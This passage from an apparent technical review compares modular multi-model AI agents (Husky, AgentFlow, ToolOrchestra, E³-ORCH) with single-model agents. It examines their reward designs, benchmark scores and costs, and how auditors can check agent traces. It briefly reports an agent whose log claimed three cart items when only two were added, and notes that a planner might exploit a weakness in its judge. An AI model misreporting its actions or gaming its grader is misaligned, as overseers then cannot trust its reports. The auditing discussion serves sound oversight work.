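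Li and colleagues chose a single reward for the whole run because they consider scores for intermediate steps brittle. They also prove that their multi-turn objective is equivalent to an average of single-turn objectives, which simplifies training. The proof rearranges the sum over turns. Each turn still receives the advantage of its whole run, so the proof doesn't show that the credit assigned to each turn is correct.

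Training changed which tools the planner chose. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Google Search fell from 66% of tool calls to 11%. Wikipedia searches rose from none to 60%, and searches within a given web page from none to about 20%. Accuracy rose much less, from 76% to 80%. An auditor who used runs from before training to learn the planner's normal behavior would find runs after training unfamiliar, even though the tools and their descriptions had stayed the same.

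### Why imitation helped one planner and hurt another

Li and colleagues compared four planners in AgentFlow, keeping the other modules the same. They averaged each planner's scores over six benchmarks covering search, general assistance and mathematics.

| Planner | Training for this role | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | none | 38.5 |
| GPT-4o | none | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | imitation of GPT-4o | 19.5 |
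| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | reinforcement learning | 55.7 |

Reinforcement learning raised the planner's score by 17.2 points. Training it to imitate a teacher lowered the score by 19.0 points, to less than half the teacher's own. GPT-4o judged answers both in training and in these tests, so if the planner had learned to exploit a weakness in the judge, we couldn't tell from the scores. That could have inflated the gain from reinforcement learning, but it can't explain why imitation did so badly.

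Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to the training objective of imitating a teacher. They argue that matching a teacher's words is not the same as solving the task, and that it doesn't teach a planner to respond to tool results or recover from errors. But Husky's planner also learned by matching a teacher's words, and it scored higher than other agents that used the same expert models, so the objective alone can't explain why the two planners had different outcomes.

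Kim and colleagues trained Husky's planner and three expert models on the same solutions, so all of them learned from GPT-4's way of dividing a task. Li and colleagues trained only AgentFlow's planner, which had to work with modules that had no such training. Husky's planner writes a tag and a sentence, while AgentFlow's also writes a justification and copies out the context that the executor needs, which gives it more chances to make a mistake.

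The starting points differ too. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already a fair planner before training, so imitation could make it worse. Kim and colleagues compared Husky with other agents but not with a version that had an untrained planner, so how much imitation helped is unknown. They also kept only solutions with correct answers, whereas Li and colleagues describe their imitation data simply as GPT-4o's trajectories. Training AgentFlow's planner on filtered solutions, or training its executor as well, would show whether either difference matters.

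### ToolOrchestra's reward for cost and preference

A planner that calls large commercial models can get the right answer at a needlessly high price. Su and colleagues therefore trained Orchestrator, ToolOrchestra's planner, with a reward based on cost, time and the user's preferences among tools as well as correctness.

For each run, the training program records how often the planner called each tool, whether the run solved the task, its cost in dollars and its duration. Cost and duration are recorded as negative numbers, so cheaper and faster runs have higher values. The program rescales each quantity across all runs of the same task, so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. It then multiplies each quantity by a weight between 0 and 1 that represents how much the user cares about it, and adds up the results. A run that fails to solve the task gets a total of 0.

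Suppose a user gives correctness a weight of 1, cost a weight of 0.5 and everything else 0. Three runs on the map question might then score as follows.

| Run | Cost | Correct? | Rescaled cost | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| two searches and Python | 2 cents | yes | 0.75 | 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 1.375 | +1.01 |
| one call to GPT-5 | 5 cents | yes | 0 | 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 | +0.36 |
| a guess by a small model | 1 cent | no | 1 | 0 | −1.36 |

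The last column uses the same formula as AgentFlow's. Both correct runs have a positive advantage, but the cheaper run's is nearly three times as large. In this example the cheaper run also happens to leave a better trace, but the reward would equally favor a cheap model's unsupported answer if it was right.

When every run solves a task, correctness doesn't vary between runs, and the program sets any quantity that doesn't vary to zero. The planner then learns only to solve the task at lower cost, in less time or in a way that better fits the preferences.

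The preference part rewards more calls to a favored tool, whether or not they are useful, and only the weights on cost and time discourage extra calls. Weights can't be negative, so a user who wants to avoid web search for privacy can reward the alternative but can't directly penalize web search.

Su and colleagues varied the available tools and their prices during training and added preference instructions to the tasks, to teach the planner to respond to such differences. The planner can therefore make different calls for the same question when the tools, prices or preferences change. To judge a choice of tool, an auditor needs the prices and the user's instructions as well as the tool descriptions.

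For some tasks, Su and colleagues require more than a matching answer. They had a language model invent databases, tools and user requests, along with a correct sequence of calls for each request. A run succeeds only if it leaves the database in the right state, mentions certain required information, and operates on the same database entries as the correct sequence. They also removed any task that a model could solve without acting. This approach addresses one problem in the invented AgentFlow group, where an answer from memory received the same reward as one found by searching, but it works only for tasks that come with a known sequence of calls.

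### Rewards for single decisions

A single reward for the whole run gives a good search the same credit as a bad one that follows it. *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tries to tell them apart by repeating parts of a run. Its planner first sets a milestone, such as finding the areas of two states. It then writes a plan that divides the milestone into subtasks and assigns each to an executor, a model with its own tools. After the executors return their results, the planner sets another milestone or answers the question.

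During training, the program starts with several complete runs and picks milestones or plans from them at random. For each one, it keeps everything that came before, has the planner decide again, and lets the new run continue to an answer. This produces a tree of runs with shared beginnings. For example, if the area of Texas was an earlier milestone, the program could hold that result fixed and compare several plans for finding the area of Washington. A bad search for Washington would count against the plan that contained it, and the Texas milestone would get credit for every successful run that continued from it.

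Each decision gets a performance reward based on how many of the *n* runs that follow from it end correctly. If *k* of them do, the reward is the estimated probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in *n* runs:

*R* = 1 − B(*k* + 1, 2*n* − *k* + 2) / B(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1)

B is the beta function, a standard function in probability theory. With no successes, the reward is 0.5 regardless of the number of runs. One success in one run gives 0.83, and four in four give 0.996, because more runs provide more evidence. Two successes in four runs give 0.92, more than one success in one run, although the success rate is half as high. The formula thus measures how certain it is that a decision sometimes works, which is not quite the same as how well it works.

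Two further rewards cover cost and form. The cost reward compares a decision with alternatives that share the same history. The form reward is 1 if the milestone or plan runs and has all its required parts, and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues compute a separate advantage for each of the three rewards, then combine the advantages. They also tested the method without some of these choices, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both planner and executor.

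| Training | Mathematics | Simulated household and shopping tasks | Research questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| full method | 52.3 | 66.5 | 14.2 |
| independent complete runs instead of a tree | 48.8 | 62.3 | 10.0 |
| plain success rate as the performance reward | 50.1 | 63.2 | 12.5 |
| all rewards added before computing one advantage | 50.5 | 64.5 | 12.9 |

Replacing the tree with independent runs lowered scores by 3.5 to 4.2 points and made the agent use more text. This supports giving credit to individual decisions, but the tree's advantage may not come entirely from better credit for right answers, because the cost reward also loses its matched comparisons when runs don't share histories. The performance formula did better than the plain success rate in all three groups of tasks, despite its odd ranking of small samples.

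The last row is relevant to ToolOrchestra, which also adds its rewards before computing an advantage. Liu and colleagues lost 1.3 to 2.0 points by doing this. The two methods are only loosely comparable, because ToolOrchestra rescales each quantity before adding it, while Liu and colleagues added the raw rewards.

Even this method scores a whole plan, including all the executors it assigns, rather than every choice of tool. The executors' own tool calls get no separate reward. Credit still comes from the final answers, so a plan to recall both areas from memory would do as well as a plan to search for them if the answers were right equally often. The form reward would not distinguish the two plans either, since both would run.

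## What the split gains and costs in accuracy and money

Few developers would split an agent's work among several models just to get a better record of what it did if the split made the answers worse or much more expensive. Published scores rarely show whether it does, because the systems compared usually also differ in their tools, training and budgets. Husky, AgentFlow and ToolOrchestra all did well against the systems their developers chose for comparison, but something other than the split could explain part of each system's lead.

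### Husky's results in 2024

Kim and colleagues tested Husky on 14 datasets: four on mathematics, four on tables, three on factual questions, and three that mix fact-finding with calculation. The planners had 7, 8 or 13 billion parameters, and the code, math and query models had about 7 billion each. These models are now old and small, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing agents of the same period.

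All the rival agents used Husky's expert models. Lumos was the most similar rival, because it and Husky's smallest planner both started as Llama 2 7B. Husky scored 77.9% to Lumos's 54.9% on GSM8K, and 32.7% to 26.8% on HotpotQA. Its lead was much smaller on TAT-QA, which asks about financial tables and text (42.2% to 41.0%), and on Bamboogle, whose 125 questions each take several searches (54.4% to 52.0%, or three questions). Sharing the experts gave Husky a small advantage, because its planner had learned to write steps for them, while Kim and colleagues had to translate the other agents' calls, for instance by sending a calculator call to the code model.

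The map question comes from HuskyQA, a dataset that Kim and colleagues built for this evaluation. They looked up pairs of facts, such as the areas of two states, and had GPT-4 write questions that need both facts but state neither. Husky answered 20.9% of the 292 test questions correctly with its 7B or 8B planner and 25.0% with its 13B planner. Lumos got 9.6% and ReAct got 7.2%. GPT-4o got 26.0%, three questions more than Husky with the 13B planner.

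GPT-4o had no tools and had to recall the facts, so this result is stronger evidence for the value of search and Python than for the value of dividing the work. Even the best systems in 2024 got about three in four of these questions wrong, so most of the Husky traces an auditor read on HuskyQA would end in a wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues also measured or looked up GPT-4's scores without tools on all 14 datasets. GPT-4 scored higher than Husky with the 7B planner on eight of them, sometimes by a wide margin.

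| Dataset | Husky, 7B planner | GPT-4, no tools |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind Mathematics (school mathematics) | 58.2 | 47.5 |
| IIRC* (facts and calculation) | 33.0 | 28.0 |
| HuskyQA (facts and calculation) | 20.9 | 20.2 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several passages) | 32.7 | 39.4 |
| TabMWP (word problems with tables) | 77.6 | 96.2 |
| MultimodalQA (text and tables) | 46.7 | 66.0 |
| TAT-QA (financial tables and text) | 42.2 | 73.1 |

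GPT-4's largest leads were on questions about tables. These questions come with most of the information needed to answer them, so a search adds little, and the agent depends on how well its models interpret that information. A larger planner didn't help on TAT-QA, where all three versions of Husky scored about 42%.

### The math model on its own

A better test of splitting is to let one of Husky's expert models do the whole task. Kim and colleagues did this with DeepSeekMath 7B, the model from which they built Husky's math expert. It solved each problem in a single chain of thought, without a planner or tools. The last ten rows of the table cover parts of two datasets that Husky had not trained on.

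| Problems | Math model alone | Husky, 7B planner |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.2 | 77.9 |
| MATH | 42.1 | 40.9 |
| Multiplication and division | 64.1 | 86.8 |
| Basic mathematics | 44.3 | 62.0 |
| Calculus | 28.3 | 44.6 |
| Number theory | 44.4 | 53.9 |
| Algebra | 39.6 | 43.7 |
| Gain | 55.5 | 56.8 |
| Probability | 45.2 | 44.9 |
| General | 53.3 | 51.7 |
| Physics | 51.2 | 45.9 |
| Geometry | 57.3 | 46.2 |

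The math model did better alone on both familiar datasets. Kim and colleagues suggest that its original developers had trained it extensively on GSM8K and MATH problems, with solutions written as a single chain of thought.

On the unfamiliar problems, Kim and colleagues count gains from working in steps in eight of the ten groups with the 8B planner, though two of those gains are smaller than one percentage point. The count is seven with the 13B planner and six with the 7B planner, which is shown here.

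Much of the benefit seems to have come from Python. Husky's biggest lead was in multiplication and division, where exact calculation matters most, and the math model used alone had no code interpreter. In geometry and physics, the math model alone beat all three versions of Husky. This may be because Husky's planner, a general model, decides how to approach the problem, and the math specialist works only on the steps it receives.

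The experiment therefore compares a split system that has Python with a single model that doesn't. To isolate the effect of the split, Kim and colleagues would have had to give the math model Python in its own context or take Python away from Husky.

### What replacing one model can show

A modular design also makes it easy to replace one expert model without changing the rest, as Kim and colleagues did with the math model. Any change in the score beyond chance then comes from the replacement.

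Building the math expert on Tulu 2 7B instead of DeepSeekMath lowered Husky's score from 77.9% to 49.3% on GSM8K, from 49.1% to 17.6% on MathQA, and from 20.9% to 14.0% on HuskyQA. Building the code expert on CodeTulu 7B, a weaker coding model, lowered the score from 77.6% to 42.6% on TabMWP but only from 42.2% to 40.5% on TAT-QA. Kim and colleagues chose datasets on which Husky often used the expert being tested, so the drops would probably be smaller on an average task.

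The version of Husky with Llama 3 8B in every trained role scored 9 points lower on GSM8K and 20 points lower on MathQA than the version with the same planner and Husky's usual experts. It did almost as well on HotpotQA and scored 2 points higher on FinQA, another set of financial questions. Specialist models thus helped a great deal in mathematics but little in most other areas.

The effect of swapping a model depends on the models around it, so the 28.6-point drop on GSM8K is not the math expert's share of Husky's 77.9 points. A single-model agent would also do worse if its model were weaker at mathematics, so the drop does not show that splitting helps. A small drop could mean either that the planner rarely uses the expert or that the replacement does the expert's steps equally well. An auditor can tell which by counting the tags in the traces.

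Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, deal with the dependence between models by swapping two roles in every combination. In their teams, a planner writes a plan and an executor carries it out, calling tools over many turns. These are the percentages of correct answers on FinanceBench, a set of questions about financial documents, with a 4-billion-parameter and a 27-billion-parameter model from the same family:

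| | Small executor | Large executor |
|---|---|---|
| **Small planner** | 28.7 | 60.0 |
| **Large planner** | 20.0 | 57.3 |

Upgrading the executor adds 31.3 points with the small planner and 37.3 with the large one, an average of 34.3. Upgrading the planner lowers the score by 8.7 points with the small executor and 2.7 with the large one, an average change of −5.7. These averages are called Shapley values, after a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. They add up to the full difference in score between the all-small and all-large teams, while the effects of single swaps generally don't.

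On FinanceBench, a developer who can afford only one large model does better to use it as the executor. On MedAgentBench, which tests work with medical records, the same upgrades added 29.0 points for the planner and only 3.0 for the executor. The executor costs a median of six times as much per task as the planner because it has to read everything the tools return. A cheap executor can therefore save a lot of money on tasks where planning is the hard part.

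### AgentFlow before and after training

Li and colleagues compared AgentFlow with single-model agents on ten benchmarks. All systems in the table except GPT-4o are built on 7-billion-parameter models. GAIA is a set of practical research tasks for AI assistants, and the other columns each average several benchmarks.

| System | Search questions | GAIA | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
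| AgentFlow, trained planner | 57.3 | 33.1 | 51.5 | 63.5 |
| AgentFlow, untrained planner | 47.2 | 17.2 | 31.7 | 56.5 |
| Best single-model agent | 39.0 | 19.1 | 37.0 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o, no tools | 49.1 | 17.3 | 35.1 | 45.5 |

Before training, AgentFlow had the same four modules and tools as afterward, but it beat the best single-model agent only on search questions and trailed it by 2 to 5 points in the other three categories. The modular design alone did not put AgentFlow ahead overall, and it took a clear lead only after its planner was trained with reinforcement learning.

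The leading single-model agents on GAIA and mathematics, Search-R1 and ToRL, were also trained with reinforcement learning, so comparing AgentFlow with them is fairer than comparing it with a model that lacks such training. But Search-R1 specializes in searching and ToRL in running code, while AgentFlow can do both. This wider choice of tools may partly explain AgentFlow's advantage on GAIA, where tasks vary widely.

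AgentFlow's scores also depend heavily on the test conditions. When Liu and colleagues trained and tested it with the same 7B model in 2026, it scored 16.2% on GAIA, about half the 33.1% that Li and colleagues report. Li and colleagues used only GAIA's text questions, and the two groups used different training data and tools. Comparing scores across papers is unwise when two tests of one system differ this much.

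### Where Orchestrator's accuracy and savings come from

ToolOrchestra's main claim is about both accuracy and cost. Su and colleagues tested its planner, Orchestrator, on FRAMES and on the text-only questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many academic subjects. The basic tools in these tests are mainly search and Python. Cost and time are averages per question over both benchmarks.

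| Main model | What it can call | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | nothing | 23.4 | 66.3 | 6.2 cents | 4.1 min |
| GPT-5 | basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 30.2 cents | 19.8 min |
| Qwen3-8B | basic tools | 4.7 | 26.5 | 1.3 cents | 2.2 min |
| Qwen3-8B | basic tools and other models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 27.6 cents | 18.3 min |
| Orchestrator | basic tools and other models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 9.2 cents | 8.2 min |

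Orchestrator scored 2 points higher than GPT-5 with basic tools on both benchmarks, at less than a third of the cost. But GPT-5 is one of the models Orchestrator can call, so the result doesn't show that an 8-billion-parameter model can outperform a much larger one on its own.

Orchestrator is Qwen3-8B after further training, so the three lower rows help separate the effect of training from that of access to other models. Access to other models raised Qwen3-8B's score on Humanity's Last Exam by 25.9 points, and training added another 6.5. The savings came from training, which cut the cost by two-thirds. The untrained planner relied heavily on GPT-5, and it was less accurate than GPT-5 with basic tools and almost as expensive. GPT-5 also did worse when it could call other models, so a stronger planner does not necessarily make better use of them.

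The result on τ²-Bench is less clear. Orchestrator scored 80.2, against 77.7 for GPT-5 with basic tools in the same test. But OpenAI had reported 84.2 for GPT-5, a score Su and colleagues could not reproduce. Orchestrator did reduce the use of GPT-5, calling it in only about 40% of its steps.

The savings also depended on which models were available. With the unfamiliar replacement models, which did not include GPT-5, Orchestrator's score on Humanity's Last Exam fell to 22.0% and its average cost rose to 34.8 cents. GPT-5 with basic tools was cheaper and more accurate. The other planners cost more than Orchestrator with the replacement models, so part of the increase reflects the models' prices.

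### Comparisons with single-model agents in 2026

Current evidence favors a single model for questions that need several facts but fit comfortably in one context, like the map question. It leans toward divided systems for long tasks with many tool calls, especially when those systems combine models of different prices. This second conclusion is less certain because the single-model agents in those tests usually had less training or less time.

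Systems need to be compared at an equal budget because a system can often become more accurate by using more computation. In best-of-N sampling, for instance, a model answers the same question several times and a selection rule picks one answer. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) reports that with Google's Gemma 4, this method used 4.5 times as many tokens per correct answer as a plain prompt on one set of tasks, and 2.2 times as many on another. Jiang and colleagues mention a widely cited result from Anthropic that has the same problem. Anthropic's research system, in which a lead agent directs several others, did 90.2% better than a single agent on an internal benchmark, but it also used far more tokens.

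*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) controls for this by giving every system the same number of reasoning tokens. It tests models from three families and five ways of dividing the work on FRAMES and MuSiQue. A single model did as well as the divided systems or better, unless it had trouble using the information in its context. This suggests that many reported gains came from extra computation. The five designs include debates between models and parallel work on subtasks, so the paper does not directly test Husky's tags.

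Dividing the work may still allow the use of smaller models. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a system of 8-billion-parameter models matched a single 32-billion-parameter model with tools on GAIA, but only when its planner reasoned before acting. Without that reasoning, dividing the work gave mixed results compared with one 8B model that called the tools itself. Tools raised that single 8B model's GAIA score by 10.4 points but lowered its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by 5.0 points, because search results displaced correct answers the model could give without them.

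Most comparisons add a planner and divide the work at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of decisions about value-added tax, includes a version with a planner and only one worker. Comparing it with a plain single agent shows what the planner adds, and comparing it with versions that have more workers shows what further division adds. At least one version with a planner did better than the plain agent on some measure.

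The broadest comparison on longer tasks is by Liu and colleagues, who gave every system the same tools and the same model to carry out the work. These are some of their results with GPT-5-mini as that model. WebShop is a simulated online store.

| System | Design | GAIA | Humanity's Last Exam | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | single agent | 29.1 | 16.8 | 77.2 |
| Reflexion | single agent that reviews its failures | 30.6 | 17.9 | 79.1 |
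| MAS-Zero | untrained planner | 33.5 | 19.1 | 82.3 |
| AgentFlow | trained planner | 42.4 | 23.6 | 86.5 |
| E³-ORCH | trained planner | 45.7 | 26.2 | 89.4 |

The untrained planner did only 1 to 3 points better than Reflexion. AgentFlow and E³-ORCH had much larger leads, but neither of the single agents they were compared with had been trained for these tasks. The table is therefore good evidence that training a planner improves results, but weaker evidence that a divided system would beat a single agent with the same amount of training. Liu and colleagues found that E³-ORCH got 1.16 to 1.59 times as much performance per token as the best competing system. That measure counts only the tokens the executors write, so it leaves out the planner's output and everything the models read.

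The clearest savings come from mixing models. Jiang and colleagues tested teams with a planner, a verifier that checks the plan, and an executor on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that require many different tools. With GPT-5.4 in all three roles, the team completed 68.7% of the tasks at 12.6 cents each. A team with GLM-5.1 as planner, GPT-5.4 as verifier and the inexpensive MiniMax-M2.7 as executor completed 83.8% at 3.9 cents each. Both teams divide the work the same way, so the result shows the value of choosing a suitable model for each role. It doesn't show how either team would compare with one model working in a single context. Jiang and colleagues cite scores of about 50% for single agents using GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark, but those agents ran in different software.

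Traces can help test such claims, as a study of software tasks shows. *Collective Reasoning, Single-Writer Execution* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model makes every tool call and three others occasionally review its next step. The system completed 78 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, while the main model alone completed 62. But only the full system got another attempt, with more time, at tasks it had not finished within the original limit.

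Yang and colleagues examined 186 rounds of review in the full system's traces. The reviewers gave substantive advice in 20 of these rounds and suggested a different step in 12. The main model adopted part of the suggestion in two rounds and kept to its own plan in the other ten. Advice partly adopted in two rounds can hardly account for 16 additional tasks, though writing down its plan for the reviewers may have helped the main model in other ways.

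## Checking a run from its record

Yang and colleagues had kept the traces, so they could measure how much their reviewers contributed. An auditor can judge a single run similarly, by going through its trace one step at a time. This is fairly orderly with a modular agent, because every step goes through the same few models and each produces text that the program can store.

### Five checks for each step

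The auditor asks five questions about a step, in the order in which the agent produced the text:

1. Does the step follow from the question and the solution history?
2. Does the tool tag fit the step?
3. Does the code or query express the step?
4. Does the raw result answer the step?
5. Does the rewritten output match the raw result?

To answer each question, the auditor compares a few short pieces of text and doesn't have to keep the whole run in mind. The first check that fails also suggests where to look for the cause: the planner for the first two, the expert model for the third, the tool for the fourth and the rewriter for the fifth. That failure may cause later ones, since a badly worded query usually brings back a useless result.

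Here are the five checks for the last working step of the map question, in which the agent ran `print(round((268597 - 71362) / 100))`.

| Check | What the auditor compares | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Step | "Compute the difference in area between Texas and Washington on the map" with the question and history | The question asks for this difference, and the history already includes both areas. |
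| 2. Tag | [code] with the planner's instruction | The tag fits, because the instruction assigns numbers of at least 100 to [code]. |
| 3. Code | the code with the step, the history and the scale in the question | Both areas match the history digit for digit. The code subtracts them, divides by 100 and rounds, as the question requires. |
| 4. Raw result | 1972 with the step | Running the code again gives 1972. The size is plausible, since Texas alone would cover about 2,686 square inches. |
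| 5. Output | "Texas will be 1,972 square inches larger than Washington on this map" with 1972 | The number matches. The unit comes from the question, and the result is positive, so Texas is the larger state. |

The step passes all five checks, but the answer could still be wrong. The third check compares the two states' areas only with the history, so a wrong area from either search would pass. The auditor also has to check both searches and then compare the planner's final answer with the last output.

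Without an agreed order of checks, even experts attribute the same mistake to different parts of a system. For *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had specialists mark the errors in 148 agent traces. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) examines one of these traces, in which an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with malformed arguments. The annotators blamed the tool call in two steps and the model that wrote the arguments in the next two. Under the five checks, all four steps fail the third check, wherever the error message appears in the log.

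### The evidence each tag leaves

An auditor can run all five checks only on [code] and [search] steps. On a [math] or [commonsense] step, the auditor can run the first two checks but then has only a model's text to judge.

| Tag | Evidence in a full trace | How to test it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| [code] | the code and its result | run the code again | whether the code does the right calculation with the right values |
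| [search] | the query, the snippet and, if stored, its source | compare the snippet with the source | whether the source is right |
| [math] | the model's working | solve the step afresh | whether the auditor's own solution is right |
| [commonsense] | usually a short statement | look up the fact or repeat the reasoning | where the model got the statement |

Code leaves the best evidence, but rerunning it requires the same versions of Python and its libraries. The result can still differ if the code depends on something that changes, such as today's date.

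A search is harder to repeat, because Google may return a different page next month. The auditor needs the original snippet, the address of its source and preferably a copy of the page. Husky reads only the snippet, so the auditor has to check both whether the agent used the snippet correctly and whether the snippet gives a true and relevant figure. For example, a state's area can include or exclude its lakes and coastal waters. The auditor can't tell which from "71,362 square miles" alone, but the source should make it clear.

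A log entry that marks a tool call as successful doesn't prove that the result is complete. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, confirmed 91 cases in which scientific tools appeared to work but returned incomplete or misleading information without a warning. They looked for likely faults, so the number doesn't indicate how often ordinary calls fail. These cases are still a good reason to make the fourth check against the source when the answer depends on having every record.

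When the agent leaves no evidence for a math step, the auditor can sometimes produce it. In the earlier example about integers, a line of Python that tests every integer from −20 to 20 would have shown that the math model's range was wrong. It is best to run such a test before reading the model's working, because the working may make a wrong approach seem natural.

For a [commonsense] step, asking the same model again is a weak test, since it may repeat its mistake.

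### What a complete trace needs

Husky's solution history is enough for the planner to continue, but not for an audit. With the history and the question, an auditor can do only the first check. The second needs the tag, the third needs the code or query, and the fourth and fifth need the raw result. Kim and colleagues leave all of these out of the history, so a developer has to log them separately.

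*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes a tool's response from a model's interpretation of it. Husky's history keeps only the interpretation, so an auditor can't tell from it whether the two disagree.

An auditor also needs to know exactly what input each model received. Before every model call, TRACE, the auditing system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), logs the complete context and the request sent to the model's provider, so a researcher doesn't have to infer the input from the answer. TRACE also records both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reports, because the model behind a name can change.

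A run can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's choices, such as a search timing out or a provider refusing a call. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) therefore recommends recording software versions, errors, retries, human interventions and the reason the run ended. A researcher can then tell a scientific failure from a technical one and regrade the run without repeating it.

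Finally, it helps to record how values move between steps. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace agents' evidence, recommends recording where each argument of a tool call came from and which later steps used the result. On the map question, an auditor can follow the unusual number 71,362 by eye, but a value such as 100 could have come from several places.

For an agent like Husky, a complete trace would contain the following.

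| What to store | What it is for |
|---|---|
| **Once per run** | |
| the question, the final answer and how the run ended | comparing the answer with the last output and identifying unfinished runs |
| standing instructions, worked examples and tool descriptions | judging the planner's steps and tags |
| model names, both requested and reported, and settings such as temperature | knowing which models ran |
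| versions of the software, the tools and the trace format | repeating calculations and reading the log correctly |
| **For every step** | |
| the exact input to each model and its full reply | all five checks |
| the step and its tag | checks 1 and 2 |
| the code or query, and the origin of each value in it | check 3 |
| the raw result before any rounding or shortening, with errors and retries | checks 4 and 5 |
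| for a search, the source's address, a copy of it and the time | check 4 |
| the rewritten output | check 5 |

An easy way to test whether a trace is complete is to have another person audit the run without access to the agent. *AgentAudit* (2026) builds this condition into its software, whose ten evaluation modules use only the stored trace to assess matters such as planning and tool selection.

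Asking the agent to explain itself afterward can't fill the gaps, because the explanation would be new text, not a record of the run. Software can still help people search a long trace. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes "audit agents" that answer questions about a research agent's work. In their read-only setting, they cannot change the trace and must base every claim on material already in it.

Common logging practice does not cover the full list. OpenTelemetry, an open project that defines standard formats for records of running software, has fields for a tool call's arguments, identifier and result. However, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* make the text going into and out of a model, including tool calls and their results, "Opt-In", so a developer must choose to record it. A log of model calls without this text could include the number of tokens a model produced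 but not its search queries or their results.

This default makes sense because users may enter sensitive or personal information, as an older version of the conventions, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, points out. Developers who remove such material should mark the gap so that an auditor can distinguish text that someone withheld from text that the program never recorded, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends. The conventions may change, since OpenTelemetry still classes them as in development.

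Even a full log takes work to audit. In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) note that logging platforms record traces but offer no structured way to label the steps, so researchers who study agent failures keep building their own tools. Annotrace reads six trace formats and turns each run into an ordered list of steps for people or models to label.

### AgentFlow's memory and the claim of transparency

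An auditor can make more of the checks from AgentFlow's memory than from Husky's history. Li and colleagues call the memory an "explicit and deterministic record" that ensures transparency. A fixed procedure adds each entry, with details such as the time, the turn number and any error signals.

An auditor can therefore compare the sub-goal with the chosen tool, the command and the result. But AgentFlow's search tools return only summaries, so the auditor can't do the fifth check after a search. The verifier's judgment is a model's opinion on the fourth check, so an auditor can use it to find doubtful results but still has to examine the results.

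Li and colleagues base their claim of transparency on this design. The analyses they list cover accuracy, planning, the reliability of tool calls, training efficiency, and the effects of larger models and more turns. In none of them do people use the memory to find a mistake, so they don't test whether the memory helps an auditor.

### How well people find errors

Researchers have tested how well people find errors in other kinds of records, including written solutions, plans and the traces of web-browsing agents. The results apply only indirectly to modular agents, but they suggest that people miss many errors even when they have the record.

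People do fairly well at checking short solutions that they can recompute. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 university students solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, each with four to seven steps. Students who read plain text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly and identified the faulty step 66.1% of the time. With an interactive graph of the steps, the figures were 85.6% and 85.2%. Both groups took about a minute per solution. But nine of every ten solutions were wrong by design, so a student who rejected all of them would have judged 90% correctly. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often people would reject a sound solution.

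Agent traces are harder to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of people using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a technology company. One task in the first study was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed.

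In another task, the agent recorded in its log that it had added three items to a shopping cart, and the participant believed it. The browser showed that it had added only two. Because the error was in the log itself, the participant needed to check the state of the cart, which here was the equivalent of a raw result.

The second study compared ways of summarizing a finished run. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's process and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, so task difficulty may explain part of the gap. The checklist also took longer, about nine minutes per wrong answer compared with seven.

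Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable, which is roughly what the first two checks establish. A sensible plan can still lead to a bad query or a misread page, and only the last three checks would catch those errors.

In the third study, participants judged some answers with the ordinary trace and others with a new interface that linked the checklist to the relevant parts of the trace. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new interface. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers in both conditions, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. The new interface reduced the average time to catch a wrong answer from 271 to 230 seconds. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared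 with 3.6 with the ordinary trace. The size of this increase is very uncertain because there were so few judgments.

A thorough audit takes far longer than four minutes. The specialists working for Deshpande and colleagues needed 30 to 40 minutes for a first pass through a trace, and nearly two hours including verification. They looked for every error and found an average of 5.7 per trace. An auditor who only wants to know whether the final answer is right could work back from it and check only the steps it depends on.

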